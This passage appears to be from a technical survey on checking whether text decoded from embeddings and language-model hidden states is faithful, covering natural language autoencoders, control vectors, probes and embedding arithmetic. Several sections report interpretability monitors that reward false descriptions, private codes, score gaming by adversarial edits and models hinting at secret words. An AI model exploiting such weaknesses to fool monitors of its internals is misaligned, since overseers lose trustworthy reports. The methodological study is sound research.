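A check that takes less work is to decode the same vector several times, as Ramesh and colleagues did with pictures. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) does this with LLMAE, which compresses a text of up to 1,024 tokens into 256 vectors and decodes them back into text. At its best, LLMAE reproduces 97% of documents word for word. To caption a photograph, a diffusion model generates a new set of 256 vectors, called a latent, from the photograph's SigLIP features, and LLMAE's decoder turns the latent into text.

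Both the diffusion model that generates the latent and the decoder that chooses the words involve randomness. To separate the two effects, Pathak and colleagues took 24 images and measured the edit distance between captions, which is 0 for identical captions and 1 for entirely different ones. When they decoded one latent five times with different random seeds, the mean distance was 0.016, and 29% of the pairs were identical. When they generated five latents for the same image and kept the decoding seed fixed, the mean distance was 0.829, so the latent determined nearly all of the text.

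Edit distance exaggerates differences in meaning between captions. For one photograph, two latents gave captions that both mentioned a squirrel, a tiled surface and a white pillar but otherwise used quite different words.

Pooled image embeddings are unlikely to give such stable text. The smaller version of LLMAE has a latent of 256 × 640 = 163,840 numbers, and its training rewards exact wording. A pooled embedding is much smaller and comes from an image, which has no wording to preserve. It therefore makes more sense to count how many captions make each claim than to compare their wording. If all ten captions mention a dog but only three mention a red collar, the collar is more likely to be a guess.

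Stable text can still be wrong. One LLMAE caption gave the text of a "MAVERICK TENNIS" sign as "Convention Tennis Tennis", and GPT-4o scored the caption 1 out of 6. If the mistake was already in the latent, decoding it again would repeat the mistake. A decoder that ignored its input would also be perfectly stable, so researchers also need to try different vectors, including the control vectors in the next section.

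### From picture to text to picture

A round trip can also start and end with an image. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt images from a code of 77 vectors. In *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, Wei, Liu and colleagues use an encoder that turns an image into 75 text tokens, and a frozen image generator that draws a new image from them. Training uses only images and reduces the difference between the new image and the original.

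Gradients can't pass through a discrete choice between words, so during training Wei and colleagues replace each choice with a weighted mixture of words that gradually narrows towards a single word. The decoded text reads like a jumbled caption, with phrases such as "dog corgi wearing white hat corgi yellow glasses".

The main danger is that the encoder and the generator develop a private code, in which words don't have their usual meanings. Wei and colleagues report that two earlier systems tended to do this because their encoders and decoders were trained together. To discourage it, Wei and colleagues froze their own generator. They then tested the text with Stable Diffusion, a generator not used in training. On COCO, images generated from their text had an FID of 6.43 (lower is better), compared with 8.08 for human captions.

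Freezing the generator may not fully remove the problem. When Wei and colleagues deepened the part of the encoder that writes the text from five transformer blocks to nine, a language model's accuracy at classifying images from the text fell from 97.0% to 93.1%. They suggest that too many layers make the text overfit to the particular generator.

A second test, unlike FID, assesses individual descriptions. Wei and colleagues gave the decoded text to PaLM 2-L, which hadn't been trained on images, and asked it questions about each photograph. With 32 worked examples, it answered 66.2% correctly from the decoded text and 63.6% from human captions. Like the ranking of films, this tests whether the text supports correct answers.

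A word in the decoded text can help an image generator without being true of the original image. For example, the text decoded from a photograph of a dog asleep in a street contains "milan", and ChatGPT then described the scene as a busy street in Milan. The photograph may show Milan, but the word would also help if it only led the generator to draw the right kind of street.

### Training on the round trip

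Tennenholtz and colleagues proposed using semantic consistency as a training reward. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) train on a round trip of this kind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic to describe hidden states of language models. A verbalizer writes a description $z$ of a hidden state $h$, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training minimizes

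$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. They report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always predicting the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1, so this measure has a baseline built in.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study. A fresh copy can't describe its own hidden states, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries that Claude wrote of the texts behind the hidden states. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to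 small reconstruction errors. The reconstructor also learns from the verbalizer's latest descriptions during this stage. FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions also became more useful for predicting facts about the input and the model's behaviour. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to mention a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions capture something that affects its output.

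But the verbalizer made many false claims about the input text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For example, it would correctly describe a passage about Korean historical records but name a source that the passage didn't mention.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from a 2026 research programme, shows that reconstruction depends little on whether the statements are true. It trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After reinforcement learning, their FVE was almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's were true of the text. Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the first NLA's claims had been true.

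Part of the explanation may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented the rest. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which covers the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also relate to the subject in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn.

Reinforcement learning removed content unrelated to the input. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps. It was the same for every input, so it took up space without helping reconstruction. A false detail that varies with the input can help reconstruction, so training may keep it.

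### Right subject, wrong details

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a round trip only tests whether a text contains enough information to identify a vector. A false description can contain enough information too. "The man who invented the telephone in Paris" identifies Alexander Graham Bell well enough, although he didn't invent it in Paris.

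*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared pairs of descriptions by running each through the reconstructor and checking which result was closer to the true hidden state. An NLA's description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is hard to distinguish from chance. Denamganaï assumed the original descriptions were true, so they may have contained errors too.

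Dingeto changed individual claims in an NLA's descriptions to see whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 after correcting for the floor, but changing a claim made a measurable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed many topics that the hidden states were known to contain. Paraphrasing a description barely affected its score, while removing the content words lowered it drastically. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject, much as ELM's scores did.

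Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use on a single description. Claims were also more likely to be true if they reappeared when the researchers decoded neighbouring positions in the text.

A better training signal might help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that predicting a single vector from a description loses some of its meaning. Suppose one description fits the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single prediction is (0, 0) in both cases, with the same average error, so the two descriptions get the same reward. They instead use a signal that distinguishes such sets of vectors. In three families of language models,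 this signal kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

### Optimized scores and shared encoders

A round-trip score is weaker evidence once someone has used it to choose the text or train the decoder. Suppose a decoder writes 64 equally accurate descriptions whose scores differ only by chance. The highest-scoring one will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Training can exploit the score's weaknesses more systematically. When Dingeto had an adversary edit false descriptions to raise their scores, the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for the false claims. Selecting by score may still improve the text, but measuring the improvement requires a test that wasn't used in the selection.

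The check can also miss errors when the same encoder produces the vector and scores the text. If $P$ gives two texts the same vector, they get the same score for every $w$, even if they contradict each other. CLIP handles negation poorly, so "a dog on a lead" and "a dog without a lead" may score almost the same. At least one of them is wrong, and a round trip through CLIP would do little to show which.

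Switching to a different encoder only partly solves this. Its vectors are in a different space, so its encoding of the text has to be compared with its own encoding of the original photograph. That tests whether the text fits the photograph, so a decoder could pass by correctly guessing a detail that the original vector doesn't contain.

Another option is to train a second reconstructor separately, so that it maps text into the original space but can't share a private code with the decoder. Dingeto tried this on small artificial systems whose correct content was known exactly. All five standard training runs produced private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

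Private codes may be less common in larger NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Their verbalizer started from a model that already wrote ordinary English, and a penalty during training kept it from drifting too far from that model. The descriptions still contained false details, even without a private code.

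For DINOv2, a round trip would need either a trained map from text to DINOv2 vectors or an image generator. With a generator, one could produce several images from the decoded text, encode them with DINOv2, and compare the average of their vectors with the original vector. Images generated from descriptions of other photographs would provide a baseline. To test a specific claim such as "a red car", one could also generate images from the same description with a blue car and check whether the red-car images are closer to the original vector. The generator's biases would affect both sets of images, so a small difference between them would be weak evidence.

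## Does the text come from the vector or from the language model?

A good round-trip score doesn't show where each word came from. If a decoder writes "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", the vector may have supplied only the wave and the language model the rest. To find out, researchers compare the decoder's text with its language prior, which is what it would have written without the right vector.

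For a single word, the comparison is a difference of log-probabilities,

$$\log_2 p(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) - \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the vector, $w_t$ is the word and $w_{<t}$ stands for the words before it. Suppose a decoder writes "a dog on a sofa". The word "dog" had a probability of 0.03 without the vector and 0.60 with it, so the vector added 4.3 bits. After "a dog on a", the word "sofa" had a probability of 0.25 without the vector and 0.30 with it, a gain of only 0.3 bits. The finished sentence looks equally sure of both. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) removes the language prior when it scores how well a text fits an image, because a model that writes text from images can favour common texts whatever the image shows.

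### What to put in the vector's place

A decoder that always received a vector in training still needs one during testing, so researchers usually replace the image's vector with a control vector. The choice of control can affect the result.

Another image's vector is usually the best control, because it is the kind of input the decoder normally receives, but the two images must have different content. Lancaster nearly got this wrong when testing *SRT Browser Read-Out Head (118K)*, which ranks photographs by how well they match a text. To create wrong pairs, Lancaster shifted a list of captions by one place. The list kept the five captions of each COCO photograph together, so 80% of the "wrong" pairs were still right. The shifted pairs had a median rank of 48,640, close to the 44,578 of the true pairs, so a weak but real signal looked like chance. When the captions were paired with different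 photographs, the median rank was 64,481.

Decoding the average vector gives the decoder's default sentence. If a decoder subtracts the mean from its inputs, the average vector becomes a zero vector. For other decoders, a zero vector may be unlike anything in training, so the output can be strange instead of typical.

Leaving the vector out has a similar problem, since the decoder may stop writing captions. A fairer comparison is with a second decoder trained without vectors. In the Generative Embedding Benchmark, Li and colleagues found that such a decoder scored 21.96. Their normal decoder scored 20.25 with zero vectors and 32.92 with the right ones.

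The choice of control can change the result considerably. Suppose a decoder's perplexity is 40 with no vector, 10 with another image's vector and 5 with the right one. Compared with no vector, the right vector lowers the loss by 3 bits per token. But a wrong vector already lowers it by 2 bits, perhaps because it prompts the decoder to write the right kind of sentence. Only the remaining 1 bit depends on which image the vector came from.

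A different kind of baseline, the nearest training caption, copies the caption of the training image whose vector is most similar. It uses the right vector, so it doesn't measure the language prior. It tests whether writing a new sentence is better than reusing an old one. This baseline can be hard to beat. RiverRider's decoder for text, discussed in the previous section, lost to a lookup among 2,000 stored texts when it used its standard output. Lookup can work for images too. According to *SRT-NLA Activation Verbalizer*, searching 10,000 captions with the average hidden state of gemma-4-31B turned up a fitting one for all five small test pictures.

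### SRT Verbalizer v1

*SRT Verbalizer v1* is a useful case to follow in full because Lancaster published the control results along with the decoder. The main version works as follows:

1. The vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B processes a photograph. The average of its hidden states over the image's positions at layer 52 gives a vector of 5,120 numbers.
2. After centring and scaling, the adapter turns this vector into 16 soft tokens of 1,024 numbers each. It has one hidden layer of 2,048 units, which makes 5,120 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 16,384 ≈ 44 million weights.
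3. The frozen language model Qwen3-0.6B writes a sentence from the soft tokens. It receives no image and no question.
4. The retrieval head described above turns the sentence into a vector and ranks 123,287 COCO photographs by their similarity to it.

Lancaster trained the adapter on 591,753 captions, which took about half an hour on one graphics card. The test used 5,000 photographs that neither the adapter nor the retrieval head had met in training:

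| Source of the sentence | Right photograph ranked first | Median rank of right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own vector | 12.3% | 20 |
| A human caption | 10.1% | 39 |
| Another photograph's vector | 0.0% | 63,541 |
| The average vector | 0.0% | 59,911 |

Random guessing would give a median rank of about 61,644, the middle of the list, and both control results are consistent with that. Across 17 control runs of this kind, Lancaster measured medians from 56,954 to 64,085.

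A median rank of 20 means that half the sentences placed the right photograph in the top 0.02%. A decoder that ignored its input would write the same sentence every time and score near chance, so these sentences must depend on the vector. Lancaster also notes that when the vectors are shifted by one photograph, the captions shift with them. This must happen here, because the decoder receives only the vector and always picks the most probable word. Shifting the vectors is a more informative test for decoders that also receive a question, because they could infer part of the answer from the question.

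The scoring system isn't fully independent of the decoder. Both use vectors from the same layer of Qwen3.8-27B, both learned from COCO captions, and the scoring system processes text with Qwen3-0.6B, the same model that writes the decoder's sentences. Lancaster partly addressed this by using a second decoder for vectors from gemma-4-31B and scoring its sentences against the same Qwen3.8-27B photograph vectors. The median rank was 25, compared with 62,970 and 59,408 for the controls, so the result doesn't depend on using the same vision-language model for both decoding and scoring. Also replacing Qwen3-0.6B in the scoring, or using photographs from outside COCO, would make the test stronger.

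### Why beating the human caption doesn't mean better description

The right photograph was easier to find from the decoder's sentences than from human captions, but Lancaster warns against concluding that the sentences are better descriptions. The retrieval head mainly detects objects. For COCO's 80 object categories, it distinguishes pictures with and without the object fairly well, with an AUC of 0.883 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The decoder's sentences suit this head because they tend to list what is in a scene, while people often mention what is unusual, such as "a stop sign mounted upside-down". The head largely misses how things are arranged, so the word "upside-down" adds little or nothing to the caption's match with the photograph.

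The decoder's rank also depends on how long its text is. The training captions had no end marker, so the decoder never learned to stop and writes until it reaches a length limit. Some of the extra text correctly names more objects, which improves the rank. When Lancaster added an end marker to the gemma version's training, the decoder wrote clean sentences of 11 to 15 tokens, but its median rank worsened from 25 to 46. That is worse than the human caption's 39, so the decoder lost its advantage over people when it wrote sentences of ordinary length.

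Longer text alone doesn't help. In another attempt, Lancaster joined three captions of each photograph into one training text. The decoder had no way to determine which three to write, so it wrote the most likely caption three times, and the median rank fell to 68.

The human score is also based on one caption per photograph, not the best of the five. People would probably do better under CIDEr. The controls still clearly show that the vector supplied information about the scene. The comparison with people mostly reflects which kinds of information the scoring system rewards.

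### Control tasks for probes

Probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's vectors, raise a similar problem. A probe might succeed because the vectors encode the property or because the probe learned the answers itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring the second possibility with a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones that the probe can learn only by memorizing them. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

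They tested this with parts of speech, using vectors from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probes' complexity, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

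Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize. Comparisons of captions from different layers of a vision model could be misleading for the same reason.

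*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because random tags can create a trivial task, in which the best solution is to memorize a tag for each word and guess the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence suggested the opposite. If a vector identifies the word, a probe can learn any labelling of words from it, so a high score on random tags reflects the vector as well as the probe.

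A control task for image decoders could give every category of object a random colour name. If the decoder learned to call new photographs of beagles "green" and teapots "violet", that would show it can attach a memorised fact to a category. It might do the same with real facts, such as writing "brown" for every horse. Shuffling the training captions at random would be a poor control task, because the test photographs are new and the decoder would have no memorised captions for them.

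A newer variant shuffles the real labels only within matched groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states help a language model reach the right answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

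### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal account of what a vector offers to a particular kind of decoder. Usable information is the amount by which a vector improves the best predictions that a given class of models can make. For a class $\mathcal{V}$, a vector $X$ and a caption $Y$,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X),$$

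where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any model in the class achieves with the vector, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it achieves without one. If the class includes every possible model, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Encryption shows why the limit on the models matters. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could break the code. But the encrypted message has almost no usable information for a reader who can't break it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though no processing can increase mutual information. Similarly, a vector may contain the number of windows in a building in a form that a larger adapter can extract but a linear one can't.

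The definition compares the losses of the best model with the vector and the best model without it, so the baseline without a vector needs its own training. Feeding zeros to a decoder trained with vectors can make the baseline worse than it should be and exaggerate the vector's contribution. The measure can also be calculated for single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this value can be negative when the model predicts better by ignoring the input. A negative value for one caption could mean that the vector pointed the decoder towards the wrong content.

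But usable information includes anything the decoder can infer from the vector, such as a skier when the vector encodes a snowy slope. The decoder can therefore beat the language prior on the word "skier" even if the vector doesn't distinguish slopes with skiers from empty ones.

### Do descriptions convey privileged information?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of where decoded text comes from, though it concerns language models. It defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. It tests two ways to describe the hidden states of a target model. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about hidden states from every position in a text. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into a language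 model without further training.

In one experiment, a decoder built from Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from the hidden states of another copy of the model, the target. One question, for example, was about the currency of a country named in the text. As a control, the same language model received the original text and the question but no hidden states. Over six kinds of facts, LIT averaged 64% correct, Patchscopes 38% and the control 64%. With Ministral-8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. Earlier work had used these questions to evaluate such decoders, but answering them evidently didn't require access to the target's hidden states.

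They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and had a language model answer questions from the reconstructed text. This method matched LIT on most kinds of facts, and both scored 79% on currencies. A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, a problem later work calls text inversion.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target, but not the decoder, on PersonaQA, a dataset of biographies of invented people. LIT got the country of origin right 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotypes of each name, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. When the facts were invented as well as the people, both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. After the shuffle, the decoder's answers agreed better with the original, stereotyped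 facts than with those the target had learned, so the decoder had apparently been guessing from the names.

They also reversed the arrangement and taught the facts only to the decoder. LIT still scored between 12% and 45%, although the target had not been taught the facts. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, because the extended version of the dataset had at most ten different answers per attribute. The study tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, mostly on question answering.

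### Replies from work on language models

Better training seems to recover some privileged information. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million examples, including some that required predicting the text before or after a hidden state. They built their own version of PersonaQA, with shuffled facts, because the original wasn't public. The decoders had to answer open questions about a person using hidden states from an input that contained only the person's name. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, though the results were too close to rank the different training mixtures.

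These scores are low, but the best possible score is unclear. The target models answered open questions about the people correctly over 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have stored the facts robustly. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspected internal states. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions named such a secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the decoder had been trained only on the original model.

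The online post *current activation oracles are hard to use* reports worse results from a stricter control. The control used 54 short passages that could appear in answers to either a complete maths problem or one with a missing measurement. The passages were identical in both cases, but the model's hidden states differed because the preceding text differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. On political topics that the target model censors, an ordinary copy of the model that read only the transcript did about as well as the oracle. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, lists text inversion and the oracle's own knowledge as separate problems.

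The post also found some real signal, because when the researchers slightly steered the model's hidden states towards pirate speech, the oracle detected it before the text had visibly changed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to strengthen such abilities by changing the training questions. Another language model splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half. The oracle must answer it from hidden states in the first half, so copying the nearby text is no longer enough.

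### What carries over to images

Text inversion is much less of a problem for image embeddings. A decoder that only recovers the text a language model received adds little, because anyone studying the model already has that text. A pooled embedding has lost much of the photograph, and the purpose of decoding it is to find out which parts remain.

Information the decoder learned in training is just as much of a problem. Suppose a DINOv2 vector represents a tall iron lattice tower and the decoder outputs "the Eiffel Tower in Paris". DINOv2 was trained without text, so the name of the city must come from the adapter or the language model. This may be a harmless translation, but the decoder could output the same text for the replica in Las Vegas. Lancaster's vectors are harder to interpret, because Qwen3.8-27B also learned about Paris in training and may have added that information before layer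 52.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, provide evidence that a decoder can get details of an image from a generator's internal states. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about a picture while Stable Diffusion 3.5 was still generating it. An adapter condensed the generator's hidden states at one step into 64 vectors, far more than a pooled embedding provides. Half of the 6,000 test questions were about details that the prompt didn't specify. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" led to a dark green letter, and the question was about its colour.

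The decoder did much better with the right hidden states than with none or with those of another picture. At step 6 of 28, it also beat a larger vision-language model that was given the unfinished picture. The decoder couldn't get a detail such as "dark green" right just by recovering the prompt, though it could sometimes guess correctly. After step 6, its answers about colour and texture improved considerably, but those about layout and lighting improved little. A stricter test would be to generate several pictures from the same prompt and swap their hidden states, so that only the details change.

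### From the right objects to the right details

Swapping in a random photograph's vector is a good way to test whether a decoder gets the main subject from the vector, but not the details, because nearly everything changes at once. Suppose a decoder mentions a skier for 90% of snowy slopes with a skier, 70% of empty snowy slopes and almost no other photographs. A random swap would usually replace the slope with a kitchen or a street, and "skier" would almost disappear from the text. The decoder would easily pass the test even though it mentions a skier for most empty slopes.

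Swapping vectors only among snowy slopes would reveal the problem, since the difference is 90% to 70%. If 80% of the slopes have skiers, the decoder's mentions of a skier are correct in

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 84\%$$

of cases. Always guessing "skier" would be right 80% of the time, so most of this accuracy comes from knowing what slopes usually contain.

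The control image should share everything that makes the claim plausible, but the claim should be false of it. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a correct sentence from one that is only plausible. For "a brown horse in a field", the controls should be images of black horses in fields. Denamganaï similarly recommends, for language models, testing descriptions against false alternatives that are just as specific. Each kind of detail needs its own matched images, because a decoder that can tell horses from cows may still describe every horse as brown.

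The scoring method also has to be sensitive to the detail. Lancaster's retrieval ranks could fail to reveal a wrong colour if the horse and the field are enough to rank the right photograph highly. One could check this by changing "brown" to "black" in correct human captions and measuring how far the right photograph falls. If it barely falls, even a median rank of 1 would be little evidence that the colours are correct.

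## What does adding and subtracting embeddings show?

Embedding arithmetic tries to change one thing about an image at a time, whereas replacing its vector with another photograph's changes nearly everything. For example, one can take the vector of a photograph of a dog in the snow, subtract a vector for snow, add one for a beach, and decode the result. If the text describes a dog on a beach, the encoder may represent the dog and its surroundings as separate parts that add together. But the text can also be correct when the arithmetic has changed almost nothing, so such results are weak evidence without controls.

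### From word analogies to blue cars

The idea comes from word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was almost the same as that between "king" and "queen" (recounted in Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*). One can therefore compute king − man + woman, look for the nearest word, and find "queen".

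Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel (2014), in *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models*, tried the same with images. They trained a shared space of 300 dimensions in which a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors. Training moves a picture of a blue car close to $v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{car}}$, so

$$I_{\text{blue car}} - v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{red}} \approx v_{\text{car}} + v_{\text{red}} \approx I_{\text{red car}}.$$

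The images nearest to such a result in a photo collection were of red cars. The paper gives examples but no success rate. The examples also depended on the starting picture clearly showing the relevant thing. Replacing "day" with "night" worked for a picture that was mainly of a building.

The arithmetic works here largely because Kiros and colleagues built addition into the sentence encoder. When they used a recurrent network that processes words in order, the regularities were much weaker, but the network was far better at matching images with sentences. On Flickr30k, it ranked a correct sentence first for 14.8% of images, compared with 4.5% for an older system that they consider roughly equivalent to their summing encoder. Summing probably does worse partly because it ignores word order, so "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" get the same vector.

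### Sums and differences as sentences

Tewel and colleagues used ZeroCap, their search-based decoder, to describe sums and differences of CLIP vectors instead of using the vectors to retrieve pictures. Subtracting a photograph of an aeroplane from a cartoon of one gave "A caricature illustration". Subtracting a picture of one basketball from a picture of many gave "a bunch". Subtracting the American flag from a picture of Obama and adding the German flag gave "Angela Merkel".

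Not every difference has a sensible description. Subtracting a skateboard from a skateboarding tournament gave "The event", but the reverse gave "schematic fossil view".

To measure success, Tewel and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 relations. For example, they subtracted a picture of sushi from one representing Japan, added the difference to a picture of pizza, and checked whether the text mentioned Italy. The table gives the share of cases in which the right word appeared among the first five:

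| Relation | ZeroCap | ClipCap |
|---|---|---|
| Building to country | 32% | 3.5% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 0% |
| Company head to company | 30% | 5% |
| Food to country | 33% | 0% |
| Leader to country | 28% | 24% |

ClipCap also received sums of CLIP vectors, so its low scores reflect its decoder more than the vectors. ClipCap was trained on COCO captions, which rarely name countries or companies. Its high score for leaders is hard to explain.

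Tewel and colleagues don't report what ZeroCap writes for the pizza picture alone, a crucial comparison for the benchmark. GPT-2 has surely learned that pizza is Italian, and many of the other starting pictures also suggest the answer. ZeroCap could therefore have achieved some of its 30% without any arithmetic.

The 320 cases aren't independent either. Each difference is used in several of them, so the choice of a single pair can cause many errors or, by luck, many successes. For example, the difference between Canberra and Australia was meant to represent "capital city", but it seems to have represented a university. Adding it to China gave "Chinese university", and adding it to the United Kingdom gave "Berkeley".

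### When is a vector a sum of parts?

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, worked out what it means for a composite concept such as "green house" to be a sum. Let $u_{ij}$ be the vector for colour $i$ and object $j$. The vectors are exact sums if

$$u_{ij} = u_0 + a_i + b_j$$

for every combination, where $u_0$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is the colour's part and $b_j$ the object's. The change from red to green is then the same for a car as for a house.

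Each part is computed by averaging. The "green" part, for example, is the mean of the vectors for all the green things, minus $u_0$. Trager and colleagues prove that parts computed this way give the sum-of-parts fit with the smallest squared error. They call the parts "ideal words" because the parts differ from the vectors of the actual words. CLIP's vector for "green house" partly reflects greenhouses, but averaging it with the vectors for green cars, bikes and other green objects leaves mostly the colour.

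Real vectors fit only approximately. The error for each combination is

$$r_{ij} = u_{ij} - (u_0 + a_i + b_j).$$

Suppose one coordinate measures greenhouse plants, and is 1 for "green house" and 0 for "red house", "green car" and "red car". The mean is 0.25, and the parts for "green" and "house" are each 0.25. The fit gives 0.75 for the green house, 0.25 for the red house and the green car, and −0.25 for the red car. It misses a third of the variation and wrongly gives the green car a positive value for greenhouse plants.

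Trager and colleagues also derive when text vectors should be sums of vectors for their factors, such as color and object. CLIP's loss treats the dot product of a text vector and an image vector as a log-probability, up to a constant, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. If the image vectors span the whole space, the text vectors are exact sums if and only if the model treats the factors as independent given the image. For example, given any photograph, learning that a phrase is about a house wouldn't change the model's odds that it is about something green.

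They tested the approximation on MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. They compared each image with 360 parts instead of 28,175 full phrases. Using the parts identified the right pair for 11.5% of images, compared with 7.7% using the full phrases and 10.0% using the vectors of the separate real words. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe pictures, accuracy was 10.8% with the parts and 12.4% with the full phrases. Dropping the error did little harm to classification and sometimes helped, but with accuracies this low, the test isn't sensitive to fine detail.

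Differences between image vectors can also modify a text vector. In another experiment, Trager and colleagues searched for pictures of a particular garment in a described setting. To the text vector for "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", they added the average image vector of the particular shirt and subtracted the average for shirts in general. This gave a ranking score of 37.0, where 100 would mean the right picture always came first. The score was 22.1 without the subtraction and 17.6 with text alone. The subtraction removes what shirts have in common, but it also cancels the offset between CLIP's image and text regions, so the gain may come from either effect.

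### Estimating the parts from images

Images are harder to decompose than phrases, because no two photographs differ only in one attribute. Berasi and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, therefore average over many photographs. They also allow for the fact that CLIP's vectors have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, which a plain sum would leave. The method works as follows:

1. Find the point $\mu$ on the sphere that is the mean of the image vectors.
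2. Project the vectors onto the flat space that touches the sphere at $\mu$.
3. Average the projected vectors for each combination, such as "rusty bucket", giving more weight to the images that CLIP matches best with that phrase.
4. Average over all the combinations that include "rusty" to get its part, and do the same for "bucket".
5. Add the two parts and map the result back onto the sphere:

$$u = \cos(\|v\|)\,\mu + \sin(\|v\|)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad v = v_{\text{rusty}} + v_{\text{bucket}}.$$

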